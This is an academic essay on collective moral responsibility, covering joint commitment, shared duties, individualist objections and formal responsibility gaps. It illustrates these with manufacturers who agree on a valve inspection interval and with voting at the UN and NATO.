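The condition about knowledge is hard to apply to firms. If three manufacturers each know that their valves crack after eighteen months but never tell one another, they have made no joint commitment to believe it, so in Gilbert's sense the group does not know. Whether the group can be blamed then depends on whether it should have known, a phrase she leaves largely unexplained. A reasonable standard would be that a group should have known whatever its members could have found out by asking one another. Otherwise, rival firms could avoid blame as a group by not sharing what they know.

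Gilbert thinks a group can feel remorse if its members commit to acting and speaking as one remorseful person would, perhaps through a representative who apologises for them all. Wilkins (2002), in *Joint Commitments*, questions whether this is an adequate account of guilt feelings, since it does not require anyone to feel anything. The answer matters little for a consortium. If the committee apologises and shortens the interval between valve checks, someone hurt by a burst valve does not also need it to feel remorse.

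### Tuomela's more demanding version

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela required more than a joint commitment. In what he called a "we-mode" group, members accept a common ethos of basic goals, values, norms and practices. They act for the group's reasons and see themselves as sharing the same fate. Such a group is not literally an agent, because it has no body or mind of its own. Its members accept aims and beliefs on its behalf and act on them much as an actor plays a part. Tuomela thought that when members intend and act together in this way, the group acts as a unit and can be responsible for what it does.

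He also tied the members to the group more closely than Gilbert does. If a we-mode group is to blame, its members are normally jointly responsible as members, and each is responsible to some extent for what the others contributed. He distinguished this from their private moral responsibility. A member can at least partly escape responsibility if it did not directly take part in the act and publicly opposed it beforehand. A firm that kept its doubts about the interval to itself would not qualify.

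Rival firms will rarely think in the we-mode. If A signs up to a common interval because it lowers A's insurance premiums, A is not acting for the group's reasons. This is not a problem for Gilbert's account, because a joint commitment does not depend on the parties' private motives. In one respect, though, a consortium is closer to a we-mode group than most companies are. Tuomela thought that most companies only approximate we-mode groups, because the owners set the goals and the employees go along with them, often just for the money. In a consortium, the firms that pursue the goals are usually the ones that chose them.

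### Whether promises would explain the same facts

Several philosophers think agreements don't require the shared commitment that Gilbert describes. *Terms of agreement* (1995), a reply to Gilbert, defends the theory that agreements are exchanged promises. It objects that the promises in her test cases are exchanged only in a thin sense, and that promises exchanged in a fuller sense can add up to an agreement. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) explains the link between the two promises by the parties' motives. Each believes that she will promise if and only if the other does, this belief moves her to promise, and each is aware of this. Mike's and Jane's obligations would then be connected without a shared commitment.

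Michael Bratman thinks that people who act together usually, but not always, have obligations to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, he traces these obligations to a moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others. His example is a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. They share an activity, but the pillager has no right to complain that his partner is slacking, because nobody can have an obligation to plunder. Gilbert replies that the obligation exists but is not a moral one. Thieves do resent partners who slack, which is some evidence for her view, though people can also resent someone who owed them nothing. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman adds that one can accept that the obligations exist without inferring that they come from a joint commitment.

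Seumas Miller makes a similar complaint in *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's 2014 book of that name. He thinks that where people have made an agreement, it is the obvious source of their rights and obligations, and the joint commitment looks superfluous. He also argues that people can act together without a joint commitment. In his example, two strangers, John and Mary, are in adjacent locked hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A device in the wall between them will give each a bar of chocolate if both insert their keys within five minutes, and each knows that the other knows this and wants one. They will surely both do it, and they will have acted jointly. But neither has expressed any readiness to commit to the other, so on Gilbert's account they have no joint commitment. If John forgets, Mary may be irritated, but he has not wronged her.

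The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a worry about circularity, since expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together and so seems to need its own joint commitment. It adds that many philosophers find the rule that no party can leave alone too strong, and might accept a commitment that a party could drop by itself. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) still counts the need for the others' concurrence in an early exit among the facts that her theory explains. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her response to Bratman, she imagines a customer choosing between artificial helpers built to his theory and helpers built to hers. The customer expects the jointly committed helpers to be more reliable but fears they will be miserable, always dreading one another's rebukes. Manufacturers who adopt a common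 standard presumably want the reliability without the rebukes.

The dispute matters for blame because, if promises explain everything, then A, B and C each made a bad promise and kept it, and there is no further party to blame. The chocolate case suggests the same, since nobody would say that a group got the chocolate in addition to John and Mary. Gilbert's case for something more rests largely on intuitions about dogs and walks, and her critics do not share all of them. Collins's argument is easier to defend because it needs only the claim that the three firms made a choice that none of them made separately.

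### What the valve makers would have to do and say

Suppose A wants to inspect valves every year, B wants to inspect them every three years, and C wants to inspect them only when a sensor shows a problem. After a long argument they settle on every two years, which was nobody's first choice. A valve then bursts after twenty months, from a crack that a yearly inspection would have caught.

On Collins's view the committee chose the interval, and it is to blame if the danger was foreseeable. To make a group decision, the firms needed only to want a single answer, bargain over it and treat the result as settled, which they could do without voting rules. If each had just announced its own interval at the meeting and left, they would have made no group decision, even if all three had happened to say two years. A would still deserve considerable blame, because it thought two years was too long and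 would have lost only a common standard by refusing. It could have kept inspecting its own valves every year, and could have done so even after agreeing unless the agreement forbade shorter intervals.

On Gilbert's account, firms must say something in particular to one another to form a joint commitment. If each firm says "we inspect every two years", they have reported three separate plans, which each can change as it likes. If each says "we will if you will", they have exchanged conditional promises, and Gilbert points out that these give nobody a reason to act until somebody has grounds to expect that the others will. If one firm asks "so it's two years for all of us?" and the others say yes in front of everyone, they have a joint commitment.

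How firms behave afterwards is often better evidence of a joint commitment than the words they used. Suppose B quietly moves to three years. If A and C protest that B had no right to do so without asking them, the three firms probably had a joint commitment. If A and C merely note the change, the firms probably had separate plans that matched for a while.

It also matters whom the delegates were speaking for. French would not count a deal between delegates in a hotel bar as the committee's decision. For Gilbert, the deal could commit the firms if the delegates had authority to do so, or if the firms later let one another know that they would go along with it. Otherwise the firms are not committed, though the delegates may have committed themselves to arguing for two years.

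For the group to be at fault, enough of the firms must then act on the commitment, and they must know or be in a position to know that the inspection interval is dangerous. The group would be most clearly at fault if the firms had shared their crack reports, seen that yearly inspections would catch most of the cracks, and agreed to treat the cracks as minor. If each firm kept its reports to itself, each is to blame for that, and the group is to blame, if at all, for never asking for them.

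Gilbert somewhat regrets her phrase "plural subject", because it made readers suspect her of believing in something spooky. The group here is just A, B and C, tied by their commitment. It may have no money and no staff, and the three can dissolve it by agreement the day after the burst. Tuomela thought that members could remain collectively responsible after their group had broken up, which seems right, since otherwise any consortium could escape blame by disbanding. But after a breakup, a customer who wants an apology from the committee would have to get it from three firms that may no longer be willing to speak together.

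## The view that firms can share duties without forming an agent

The valve makers negotiated their two-year interval. Suppose instead that A, B and C never meet. Each has reports of cracked valves in its own files and knows that the other two sell much the same product. They have no committee that could be blamed, and they have made no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Some philosophers think the three could still be at fault together, because they ought to have organised themselves.

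### Held's three pedestrians

Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible, and Erskine recounts one of her examples. Three strangers are walking down an isolated street when a small building collapses on a man. His leg is bleeding, and they all know he needs a tourniquet, but beams are in the way and moving any of them takes all three strangers. Each has a different plan, and any of the plans would save him. They argue and do nothing, and the man slowly bleeds to death.

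Held would blame the members of a random collection for failing to act only if a stranger is in dire need and they can rescue the stranger together but not separately. What to do must be obvious, and the action must have a clearly good outcome and leave no room for disagreement. The members must also be able to carry it out without prior discussion or special coordination. The pedestrians disagreed, so Held blames them, rather than for leaving the beams where they were, for failing to adopt a method of deciding, which would have made them a group that could act.

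Erskine thinks this is too lenient on the pedestrians. If any plan would do, each of them should have dropped his own and helped with somebody else's. The choice of plan would have mattered if moving the wrong beam could kill everyone. Then they would have needed a way to deliberate, but they could hardly have set one up before the man died. So Held's charge does not fit her own example very well. It fits slower and more complicated dangers better, such as cracks in a valve that take months to grow.

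### May on people in relationships

Larry May takes what he calls a middle position between French and the individualists. He thinks that groups do not exist in their own right, but that the people in them often cannot be understood "as acting in isolation from one another". Solidarity lets the members of a mob or an amateur sports team do things that none of them could do alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May calls an action collective when the people are related in a way that enables each to do what they could not do alone, and some of them have the authority to present their own acts as the acts of the group.

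Three rivals who never speak have no such representative and probably little solidarity. May also denies that a company is anything beyond its people and their relationships, so he would look for responsibility among the managers and engineers of A, B and C rather than the firms themselves. Erskine admits that May could not endorse her use of his work, because the members of her coalitions are states, which she counts as agents. She borrows only his point that relationships change what each member can do, and so what others can expect of it. That point applies to firms too, since manufacturers who share customers and suppliers can reach one another far more easily than strangers on a street can.

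*Individuals, society and the world*, a thesis on climate change that builds on May, claims that people can be collectively responsible, in a weak sense, for the predictable result of their combined acts, and that this gives them a collective duty to end the harm. This claim suits the silent firms better.

### One boat and fifteen children

Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, describes wind blowing fifteen children on air mattresses out to sea. Three adults on the beach each have one child in the water. Each adult could swim out and save one child, and any two could launch a lifeboat and save all fifteen.

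The three adults seem to have an obligation to save all the children. No single adult has it, since nobody can launch the boat alone. Nor does it amount to a duty on each adult to help launch the boat, because the third adult isn't needed if two are already launching it and can't help if the other two refuse. Björnsson adds a version in which all three are secret racists who would refuse to rescue the other twelve children because of their colour. Each swims out for her own child, and the twelve are lost. No one adult could have prevented that, but the three together could have, and they seem to be jointly to blame.

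Duties normally belong to agents that have beliefs and plans, but three people on a beach have neither as a group. According to Björnsson, Bill Wringe answers that a group can have duties if it is able to acquire the features of a moral agent. Björnsson doubts that this is enough, because acting on a duty requires some self-control, and it is hard to see what would exercise that control in a group that has not yet formed.

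Collins denies that unstructured groups can have duties and puts the duty on individuals instead. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) she argues that no individual can have a duty to do what only a group could do, but each can have a duty to take steps towards forming an organised group, which then has the duty to act. Her later book *Group duties* adds that people may discharge their duties by responding to one another in ways that bring about the outcome, whether or not they form a group. For example, one adult could shout "help me with the boat", and another could run over.

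Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the adults should reason as "we". Each should see that launching the boat is the best solution to a problem none of them can solve alone, and work out her own part from there. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, she also suggests starting with what the members know before asking what type of group they are.

Collins and Björnsson disagree partly about whether a group must be able to make decisions before it can have duties. Collins argues that fulfilling a duty, as opposed to doing the right thing by luck, earns moral praise, and that whoever earns such praise has made a decision. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, replies with the case of Fara, who is destitute and finds a wallet that a stranger has left on the next seat. She makes sure it gets back to him and never considers keeping it. She fulfills her duty not to take it without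 ever deciding not to. Björnsson also imagines strangers who form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer, each coordinating only with the nearest people. They have no common decision-making procedure, yet they seem to deserve praise for the rescue.

The human chain works because everyone can see the swimmer. Nobody can see a pattern of cracks spread across three firms' files, so the firms would probably need a procedure to deal with it. But they can need a procedure to carry out a duty without needing one to have the duty, just as people who must vote on how to rescue someone already have a reason to hold the vote.

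The dispute is also partly about words. Collins reads "the strangers must save the swimmer" as a claim about each stranger's duties. Björnsson points out that if the claim is true whenever the strangers have those duties, it is hard to deny that the group has a duty in that sense. He suggests that groups without a procedure have duties that derive from their members' duties. Igneski's *Collective Duties of Beneficence* instead derives the members' duties from the group's.

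Neither order settles who is to blame afterwards. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins warns against treating duty and blame as inseparable. A duty helps an agent decide what to do, whereas blame is a judgement that others make later. So a group could in principle be open to blame without being able to have duties. But it would be odd to blame the three adults together for not doing something they never had to do together.

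### Erskine's duty to form a coalition

Erskine holds that coalitions of the willing are not moral agents. This seems to imply that if the UN fails to act and no single state can stop a massacre, nobody has a duty to stop it. She draws on Held to avoid this conclusion.

Erskine's two objections to the pedestrian example don't apply when the bystanders are states. States do need to deliberate, because some military interventions make matters worse. They also often have time, because people planning a genocide tend to stockpile weapons and incite hatred beforehand. Erskine concludes that, where there is no better alternative, each state has a duty to help set up a group that can respond and to do its part in the response. Held's organised group has officials, a voting procedure or at least settled customs, but Erskine thinks a looser association will do if its members have compatible interests,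 are willing to cooperate and can deliberate well enough to coordinate.

She denies that sharing a responsibility dilutes it. States can achieve more together, so others may expect more of each. She extends this to states that could join a coalition but have not, since otherwise a state could avoid the heavier duties by staying out. A coalition is also only a stopgap, since even if the pedestrians had rescued the man, someone would still have had to ensure safer buildings and proper emergency services.

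The argument assumes that outsiders have a duty to protect people whose own governments fail to do so. Many would dispute that duty, or at least that it extends to war. A manufacturer's duty to protect people is much less controversial when its own product is about to hurt someone.

### Firms that knew of a hazard and never met

A can meet many of its duties about its valves without B and C. It can inspect the valves every year and warn its customers, and it is to blame on its own account if it does not. The idea of a shared duty matters only for what a firm cannot do alone. Suppose all three firms buy the same faulty alloy, and only an expensive testing station could show which valves are about to fail. No single firm can afford the station, but any two could. Each firm knows about the cracks, but none proposes a station, and a valve bursts and injures a worker.

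On Igneski's account, the three firms had a duty as a group if there was evidence that they could prevent the harm and each firm knew or should have known this. Collins and Erskine would say that each firm should have approached the others. *Injustice and collectivization in world politics* argues that people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in future have a precautionary duty now to work towards a collective that can end it. By analogy, a firm that will ship more valves next year has a further reason to approach the others. Held's pedestrians are in a different position because they did not contribute to the collapse.

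Blaming the three firms together, as well as separately, makes a difference if each of them would have refused. In that case, a letter from any one firm would have achieved nothing. Each firm's own fault was only that it didn't send a letter the others would have ignored, and by Feinberg's test that fault did not contribute to the injury. But there was no station because none of the firms cared enough to build one, so their faults together explain the injury completely. This seems to me the best argument for joint blame.

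### Vague duties, expected refusals and competition law

A firm can easily claim to have kept a duty to "take steps towards" something, because the duty doesn't specify who must move first, how much each firm should pay or what sort of body they should set up. Erskine also leaves open which states must come together in a given case and how they should divide the costs. But the first step is usually clear, even if later ones aren't. A firm can write to the other two, or say yes when one of them writes. If it has known about the cracks for five years and done neither, it has breached the duty on any reading. It is harder to judge a firm that wrote once, got a vague reply and let the matter drop.

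It can also be unclear which firms share the duty. In *Essentially Shared Obligations*, Björnsson (2014) imagines Alice, Bertha and Claudia, whose boat solvent is killing the fish in a lake. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop using it. Debra also lives there but has never polluted the lake, and nothing she can do would save the fish, so she does not share the obligation. Björnsson considers a test on which someone belongs to the group only if her choice would settle the outcome given some combination of the others' choices. Each of the three valve makers passes, because any two can pay for the station. He notes that the test may fail where the outcome has no sharp boundary, as with a severe water shortage that no single inhabitant of a city could cause or prevent. The objection from vagueness is therefore stronger against an industry of several hundred firms than against three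 manufacturers.

A may also say that B and C would have refused. Björnsson accepts that if Alice knows the other two will go on polluting, she may have no reason to stop for the sake of the fish. If a small drop in pollution would kill them faster, she may even have a reason to carry on. A could be in a similar position if withdrawing its valves alone would lead its customers to buy worse ones from B. Björnsson still thinks that the three polluters together have an obligation to save the fish, because unwillingness to fulfil an obligation does not cancel it.

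Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, is stricter with the individual members. He argues that a member who reasonably believes the others will not do their part is excused only if it also stands ready to act in case they do. A firm's readiness leaves evidence, such as money set aside for the station or a prompt answer when B's engineers ring. If A would have turned B down anyway, A is not excused by having correctly guessed that B would not do its part.

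Björnsson's polluters also know what the others will do, while rival firms are usually guessing and could find out by asking. A has a motive not to ask, because admitting to cracks gives B a sales argument. That might excuse waiting a few weeks for the engineers to confirm the cracks, but it doesn't excuse staying silent for years while people work next to the valves. If A does ask and the others refuse, it has done most of what it owed as a potential partner, though it must still warn its own customers.

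The objection from competition law concerns what firms may legally do, not what they are willing to do. Competition laws forbid rivals to make certain agreements, above all on prices, and a cautious lawyer may advise firms against meeting at all. If the law really ruled out every useful form of cooperation, the firms would have a strong excuse for not cooperating. Erskine treats whether a coalition should have legal authority to intervene as separate from whether its members have a moral duty to do so. But most people would be more reluctant to say that a company should break the law for the sake of a testing station.

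How much cooperation competition law allows depends on the country and the scheme, but a firm can ask the authorities before giving up on an agreement. Firms can also help without one. In another version of the lake story, each polluter expects the fish to die but stops anyway because she doesn't want to contribute to the harm, and the fish survive. Björnsson takes this to show that people can fulfil a shared obligation without acting jointly. Similarly, A, B and C could each send their crack reports to a safety regulator, which could compare them, so competition law would not excuse a firm that kept its reports to itself.

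The law also guards against manufacturers using safety meetings as a cover for fixing prices. Erskine concedes a similar risk with states, which could use a duty to form coalitions as a cover for bypassing the UN. The risk of price fixing is a good reason to have an outsider attend the manufacturers' meetings.

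## The view that only member firms, or only people, are responsible

A sceptic may reply that "the three valve makers are to blame together" just means that A, B and C are each to blame. This sceptic may think that a consortium is never responsible for anything but its member firms can be. A stricter sceptic thinks that only human beings can be responsible, so "A is to blame" is itself shorthand for a claim about A's managers and engineers.

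The milder view, that only member firms are responsible, is convenient because firms have money and addresses, which many committees lack. Erskine accepts it for coalitions of the willing because they lack the organisation that states have, but it is hard to defend for every consortium. If Exxon can be blamed because it has a board, a chain of command and a lasting identity, so can Alyeska, which had all three. Alyeska's owners were companies, but many ordinary companies also have corporate shareholders, and nobody thinks this excuses them. So the milder view only works for loosely organised consortia. A sceptic who wants to rule out blaming any consortium needs the stricter view, that only people are responsible, and has to give up blaming Exxon as well.

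### Why only people could be guilty

Lewis, who thought collective responsibility barbarous, gave the example of a burglary carried out by a habitual criminal and a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies the information, somebody else covers the escape, and a receiver sells the goods. Lewis thinks that "it is not one crime that we have but many", and that each person's guilt is proportionate to his own part, although people loosely say that the five share responsibility for the crime.

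Lewis's reason is that guilt measures a person's moral worth, and nobody can become a worse person through what somebody else chooses to do. A prime minister may "take the blame" for his chief of staff and lose office, but that is a rule of government, and Lewis thinks his willingness to take it is to his credit. Lewis also discusses a poor woman who steals a loaf for her starving children. The philosopher Gomperz had held society as responsible as she was, and had even blamed its "structure". Lewis replies that a structure cannot be to blame. He thinks other people are to blame for leaving her in need, not for the theft, and each only so far as he could have helped.

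This is a good argument against making one person guilty of another's act. But French claimed that a company can be guilty of its own act. Lewis's principle counts against that claim only if companies are not agents. To show that they are not, he mostly relied on the thought that people who talk about the guilt of groups mistake a figure of speech for a real thing.

Manuel Velasquez dealt with companies directly in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*. His papers on the subject make two main claims. The first is that whatever a company does, some of its members cause it to happen. The second is that people who say a company "intended" something are speaking as if it had intentions, either to describe its behaviour or to prescribe how others should treat it. Pettit can accept the first claim, since his boiling flask also contains nothing but molecules. He has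 to reject the second, mainly because of the voting argument.

Jan Narveson holds in *Collective Responsibility* (2002) that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are". He grants that people often act as they do only because they belong to a group. A's delegate would not have voted on an inspection interval if A had not sent her to the committee. But he thinks praise and blame should still be in proportion to what each person contributed.

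Seumas Miller gives individualists a way to treat a killing by several people as one crime. Suppose that killing a man takes ten people to pull a heavy lever, and that all ten want him dead. Lewis would presumably find ten separate crimes, and Narveson would have to decide how much of the death each person contributed. On Miller's account there is one killing, and each of the ten is responsible for it jointly with the other nine, because each aimed at the death, knew that the others did too, and did his part to bring it about. The group is not an eleventh party that is also responsible. Miller extends this account to votes, because people who take part in a vote, including those on the losing side, normally accept the result.

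So the valve delegates are jointly responsible for the two-year interval. It is harder to judge whether they are jointly to blame for the burst, because none of them aimed at it, and the answer depends on whether they should have foreseen it. Miller's account also fits people who act together better than people in three firms who never met.

### Whether blaming the group ends the search

Another argument for individualism is about what happens after an accident. Erin Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, imagines a car company that is considering a cheaper ignition switch. One of its three engineers insists that the switch is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists that it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The design executive vouches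 for the switch, and the board, which must defer to her, approves it by nine votes to one. The board later triples production because it expects the car to sell well. Other employees' doubts never reach the board, and six drivers die.

Erin Miller worries that blaming the company comforts people by giving them a culprit before anyone has asked which rule failed and who could have changed it. A company can feel moral pressure only through its people, and each of them may expect somebody else to act. If the blame then spreads to all the staff, some of it falls on any engineer who objected. A consortium makes this worse, because people can direct their complaints at "the committee" while staff at the member firms carry on as before.

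Hasnas (2012), a business ethicist, also argues from consequences and concludes that holding corporations morally responsible is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance.

Erin Miller identifies a risk but does not show how often it occurs. Skinner and Reilly blamed Alyeska by name and still reported the uncertified barge and the coordinator who stayed ashore. Blaming one careless engineer can end the search for other faults as quickly as blaming a group can, especially if the company wants to get rid of him.

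### What may be left over

The main objection to individualism is that an inquiry can judge every member fairly and still seem to have missed something. In *Responsibility incorporated*, Pettit argues that mitigating circumstances may partly excuse the members while the enterprise they form carries full responsibility. Cooper, who denied that statements about a group reduce to statements about its members, pointed out that people who blame a group often can't name the culprits. An individualist can reply that "somebody in that office lost my file" is true because of what one particular person did, even if the speaker doesn't know who.

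Pettit's objection is harder to answer. Erin Miller, who ultimately defends individualism, describes a case that seems to support him. A dozen pilots, under standing orders to drop all their bombs, attack a town that contains a military stronghold. A typing error has tripled the bomb load, the officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill, fog hides the damage, and the enemy has jammed the radios. Thousands of civilians die. Any blame the typist and the pilots deserve seems too small for so many deaths.

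But the size of a harm is a poor guide to how much blame there is. A small mistake, such as knocking over a candle, can burn down a street. To show that individualists have missed something, a critic needs a more precise test for when nobody is responsible.

### Three factories and three lakes

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, hold a party responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, that party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A harmful outcome for which no party passes this test falls into the responsibility gap. The test is a strict reading of the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt stated that principle in 1969 and gave examples in which he thought it failed.

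In their example, three lakes lie in a ring, with one factory between each pair of neighbours. Each factory must dump a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes beside it, and if two loads go into the same lake, the fish there die. The harm to avoid is the death of fish in any lake, since otherwise a factory could prevent the harm at one lake by endangering another. All the fish survive only if every factory dumps clockwise or every factory dumps anticlockwise. The other six of the eight possible combinations are harmful.

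Suppose first that the factories choose at the same moment. Whatever one factory does, the other two might both use the lake between them. No factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible in any of the six cases.

Now suppose the factories choose in order, each seeing the earlier choices. If the second goes the same way as the first, the third can save the fish or kill them, and it is responsible if it kills them. This covers two of the harmful cases. In the other four, the second goes the opposite way from the first, and the fish die whatever the third does. The second could not have guaranteed their survival either, because even if it had matched the first, the third could still have killed them. No factory passes the test for responsibility in these four cases.

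Joint ownership closes the rest of the gap only if the right factories have the same owner.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases with nobody responsible |
|---|---|
| All choose at once, three owners | 6 of 6 |
| Fixed order, three owners | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed order, one owner for the first and second factories | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed order, one owner for the second and third factories | 0 of 6 |

A company that owns the first two factories can make them match, but the third can still choose differently and kill the fish. A company that owns the last two can wait for the first factory's choice and copy it twice. It can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever they die. This depends on the factories choosing in order, because if they all chose at once, the company would have nothing to copy.

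Splitting control among several parties does not always create a responsibility gap. Mohsen and Naumov also describe six factories and three lakes, with two factories between each pair of lakes. Fish die only if all four factories on a lake dump into it. One controller (an AI agent in their example) directs three of the factories, and another directs the other three. Either can guarantee the fish's survival by sending its three loads to three different lakes, since no lake can then receive more than three loads. So if the fish die, both are responsible. Three firms on a safety committee would be in a similar position if each could stop a dangerous valve from being sold.

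The test applies to "agents", which can be either people or companies, so the two kinds of sceptic will apply it differently. Someone who thinks companies can be to blame will accept that joint ownership of the last two factories closes the gap. A strict individualist has to look inside the company. A manager who directs both factories is responsible, but if each factory has its own manager and the two don't talk, the same four cases are still open.

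### What the individualist can reply

One good reply is that the test is too strict. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories on a river that each have 20 kg of pollutant and decide at the same moment whether to dump it. Fifteen kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If only one factory dumps its load, the fish die and nobody passes the test, because the factory that dumped could not have stopped the other from dumping too. Most people would still blame the factory that dumped, and it is also to blame under Feinberg's test, provided the dumping was careless or worse. So part of the formal gap, where nobody passes the test, is not a moral gap. The same is true when the second lake factory does the opposite of the first, since its choice makes the deaths certain. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that one might blame it, but treat this as a different form of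 responsibility.

This reply does not help when the three lake factories choose at the same time. If two go clockwise and one goes anticlockwise, none of them chose badly given what it knew. The individualist can still point out that they could have telephoned one another or agreed on an order, so somebody may be to blame for the lack of a procedure.

Jiang and Naumov have a formal version of this idea. Suppose the two river factories decide in turn. If the first dumps, nobody passes the test for responsibility. If it had held back, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it had killed them. So the first factory could have made sure that somebody was responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call it second-order responsible for not doing so, and compare it to a conference chair who never assigns a paper to a reviewer, so that the paper goes unreviewed.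 By the same reasoning, the second lake factory is second-order responsible in all four remaining cases, since making the same choice as the first would have left the third responsible for any deaths.

There is a proof that if *n* parties each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than the *n*th. With three factories on a river, the first to act can be third-order responsible, which means responsible for nobody being responsible for nobody being responsible for the outcome. That seems a weak charge against a factory that has just poisoned a river. The proof also depends on the fixed order, and firms that draft a charter together may not have one.

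Erin Miller applies this view more naturally to people in organisations. She thinks people working in a group must meet a higher standard of care, because one decision may apply in thousands of places. A driver who fits one spare part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer that sells a million of the parts should expect about one such failure. People who know how the group works and have authority over its rules also have what she calls caretaker duties, somewhat like a parent's. In the ignition case, she blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering when others had doubts. She also blames whoever designed a safety review in which three reviewers decided by majority vote, with no dissenting report or appeal, and probably those who knowingly kept it going.

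Salviato (2024), in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, likewise denies that companies are morally responsible and holds individuals responsible for creating and maintaining bad corporate structures. He extends this responsibility to people outside the company. This matters for a consortium because the people who wrote its rules usually work for its members. If nobody on the valve committee had the job of comparing crack reports, some lawyer or manager at each firm approved a charter that didn't assign it.

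Blaming the people who designed a group covers many of the cases that seem to need a guilty group, but not all of them. The founders may have died, like one of the supervisors in Feinberg's philosophy department, and their successors may not have noticed the flaw. The flaw may also have been unavoidable. Jiang and Naumov report a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that vote on several criteria at once. Such a group can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility, where roughly speaking different people answer for different parts of the outcome, only if one member dictates its decisions. Designers cannot be blamed for failing to create a committee that avoids both problems without a dictator. The individualist can then call the harm bad luck, as List does with the stampede, but Pettit will find that hard to accept if the committee had all the evidence in its files.

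Cases are harder when the designers were a group. Suppose A's lawyer wanted someone to compare the reports, but the lawyers for B and C refused, and the firms adopted a charter that gave no one that job. B's and C's lawyers are to blame for refusing. Whether A's lawyer is also to blame depends largely on whether she could have blocked the charter, which depends on how the three firms made decisions.

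## How decision rules affect blame: states, the UN and NATO

A's lawyer could block the charter by refusing to sign if adoption required all three firms, but she could only object if two were enough. Governments have used most of the possible decision rules in organisations that keep minutes, so their experience is a useful guide to how each rule affects blame.

### Why states count and their organisations are harder

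Most writers who believe in group agents count functioning states among them. A state has offices that outlast the people who hold them, and a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties and debts. A state's laws bind even the legislators who voted against them, and officials and soldiers carry them out. These writers usually exclude failed states, which have lost such capacities.

A consortium is more like an international organisation than a state. An international organisation's members are governments with their own staff, money and lawyers, and each joined by accepting a treaty, whereas a state's citizens are individual people, few of whom chose to join. Kovras (2011), in *The UN's Moral Responsibility in the 'Spill-Over' of Genocide from Rwanda*, notes that scholars readily hold states morally accountable but hesitate over international organisations, partly because they see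 these as forums where states compete. People describe industry committees in the same way.

Kovras thinks this underrates the UN. He points out that it has its own legal personality and that its officials develop aims that no member government gave them. The legal point proves little, since a shell company has legal personality too. The work of UN staff is better evidence that the UN is more than a forum. In countries recovering from war, they have run elections, collected taxes, controlled borders and issued identity cards.

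### What happens to a member that says no

The decision rule settles whether a group can overrule a member, as Erskine's criteria require.

| Rule | Example | What stops a proposal | Effect on a member that opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | UN General Assembly | Too few votes | Usually none, as most resolutions only recommend |
| Majority, no veto used | UN Security Council | Fewer than 9 votes out of 15 | The decision can bind it |
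| Veto | UN Security Council | One permanent member voting no | There is no decision |
| Consensus | NATO | One open objection | There is no decision |
| Unanimity | Arab League, under its 1945 pact | One refusal | A majority decision binds only those that accept it |
| No rule | G7 and G20 | One leader refusing to sign | None |

The Security Council without a veto passes most clearly. In May 1994 Rwanda's government, which held one of the ten temporary seats, voted against an arms embargo on Rwanda, but the embargo was adopted. The General Assembly can also outvote any member, but the outvoted members can ignore most of its resolutions. It is like a valve committee that can conclude that a valve is dangerous but cannot send out recall notices.

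NATO's governments don't vote. A proposal passes if none of them objects, so a government can let through something it dislikes. Greece did this in 1999. The bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo was very unpopular with Greek voters, and Greece kept its own aircraft out of the campaign but did not block it.

Under the Arab League's founding pact, a government that was outvoted in the League's council had no obligation to comply with the decision. The G7 and G20 have even less structure, with no charter and no permanent staff. Their leaders publish statements that all of them can accept, and each government then decides how far to act on them. These groups last longer than coalitions of the willing, and the G20 kept its name when the African Union joined in 2023. But a G20 promise to cut tariffs is a set of separate promises, and the governments that break theirs are to blame.

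### Who is to blame when nothing happens

A member that could have blocked a harmful proposal but didn't shares the blame for it, like the states that accepted General Texas. Assigning blame for harmful inaction is more complicated.

In February 2012 Russia and China both vetoed a resolution on Syria that the other thirteen members of the Security Council supported. If either had voted yes, the other's veto would still have defeated the resolution. So neither counts as responsible on Mohsen and Naumov's test, although together they blocked it.

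Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, did not accept this kind of excuse. She said, as reported in the London Review of Books' *Why the UN is like a failed state*, that to block the resolution was "to bear responsibility for the horrors" in Syria. She was right, since a government is not excused because another government also cast a veto, just as one of Zimmerman's boulder-pushers is not excused because more people pushed than were needed. But how many deaths either government was to blame for depends on what the resolution would have achieved.

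### An agent that comes and goes

Erskine (2020), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning*, calls the UN a "transient" moral agent because of the veto. When the Security Council decides by majority, the UN can have a position of its own. When a permanent member uses its veto, the Council in effect needs unanimity, which Erskine thinks undermines both the UN's capacity to decide and the case for calling it an agent. If a permanent member abstains, the UN can still be an agent, because the decision goes ahead without that member's support. She suggests that most intergovernmental organisations are intermittent agents, since they try to combine common procedures with respect for their members' sovereignty. *Blood on the UN's hands* (Erskine, 2004) had already warned that people should call the UN a moral agent only with care and some qualification.

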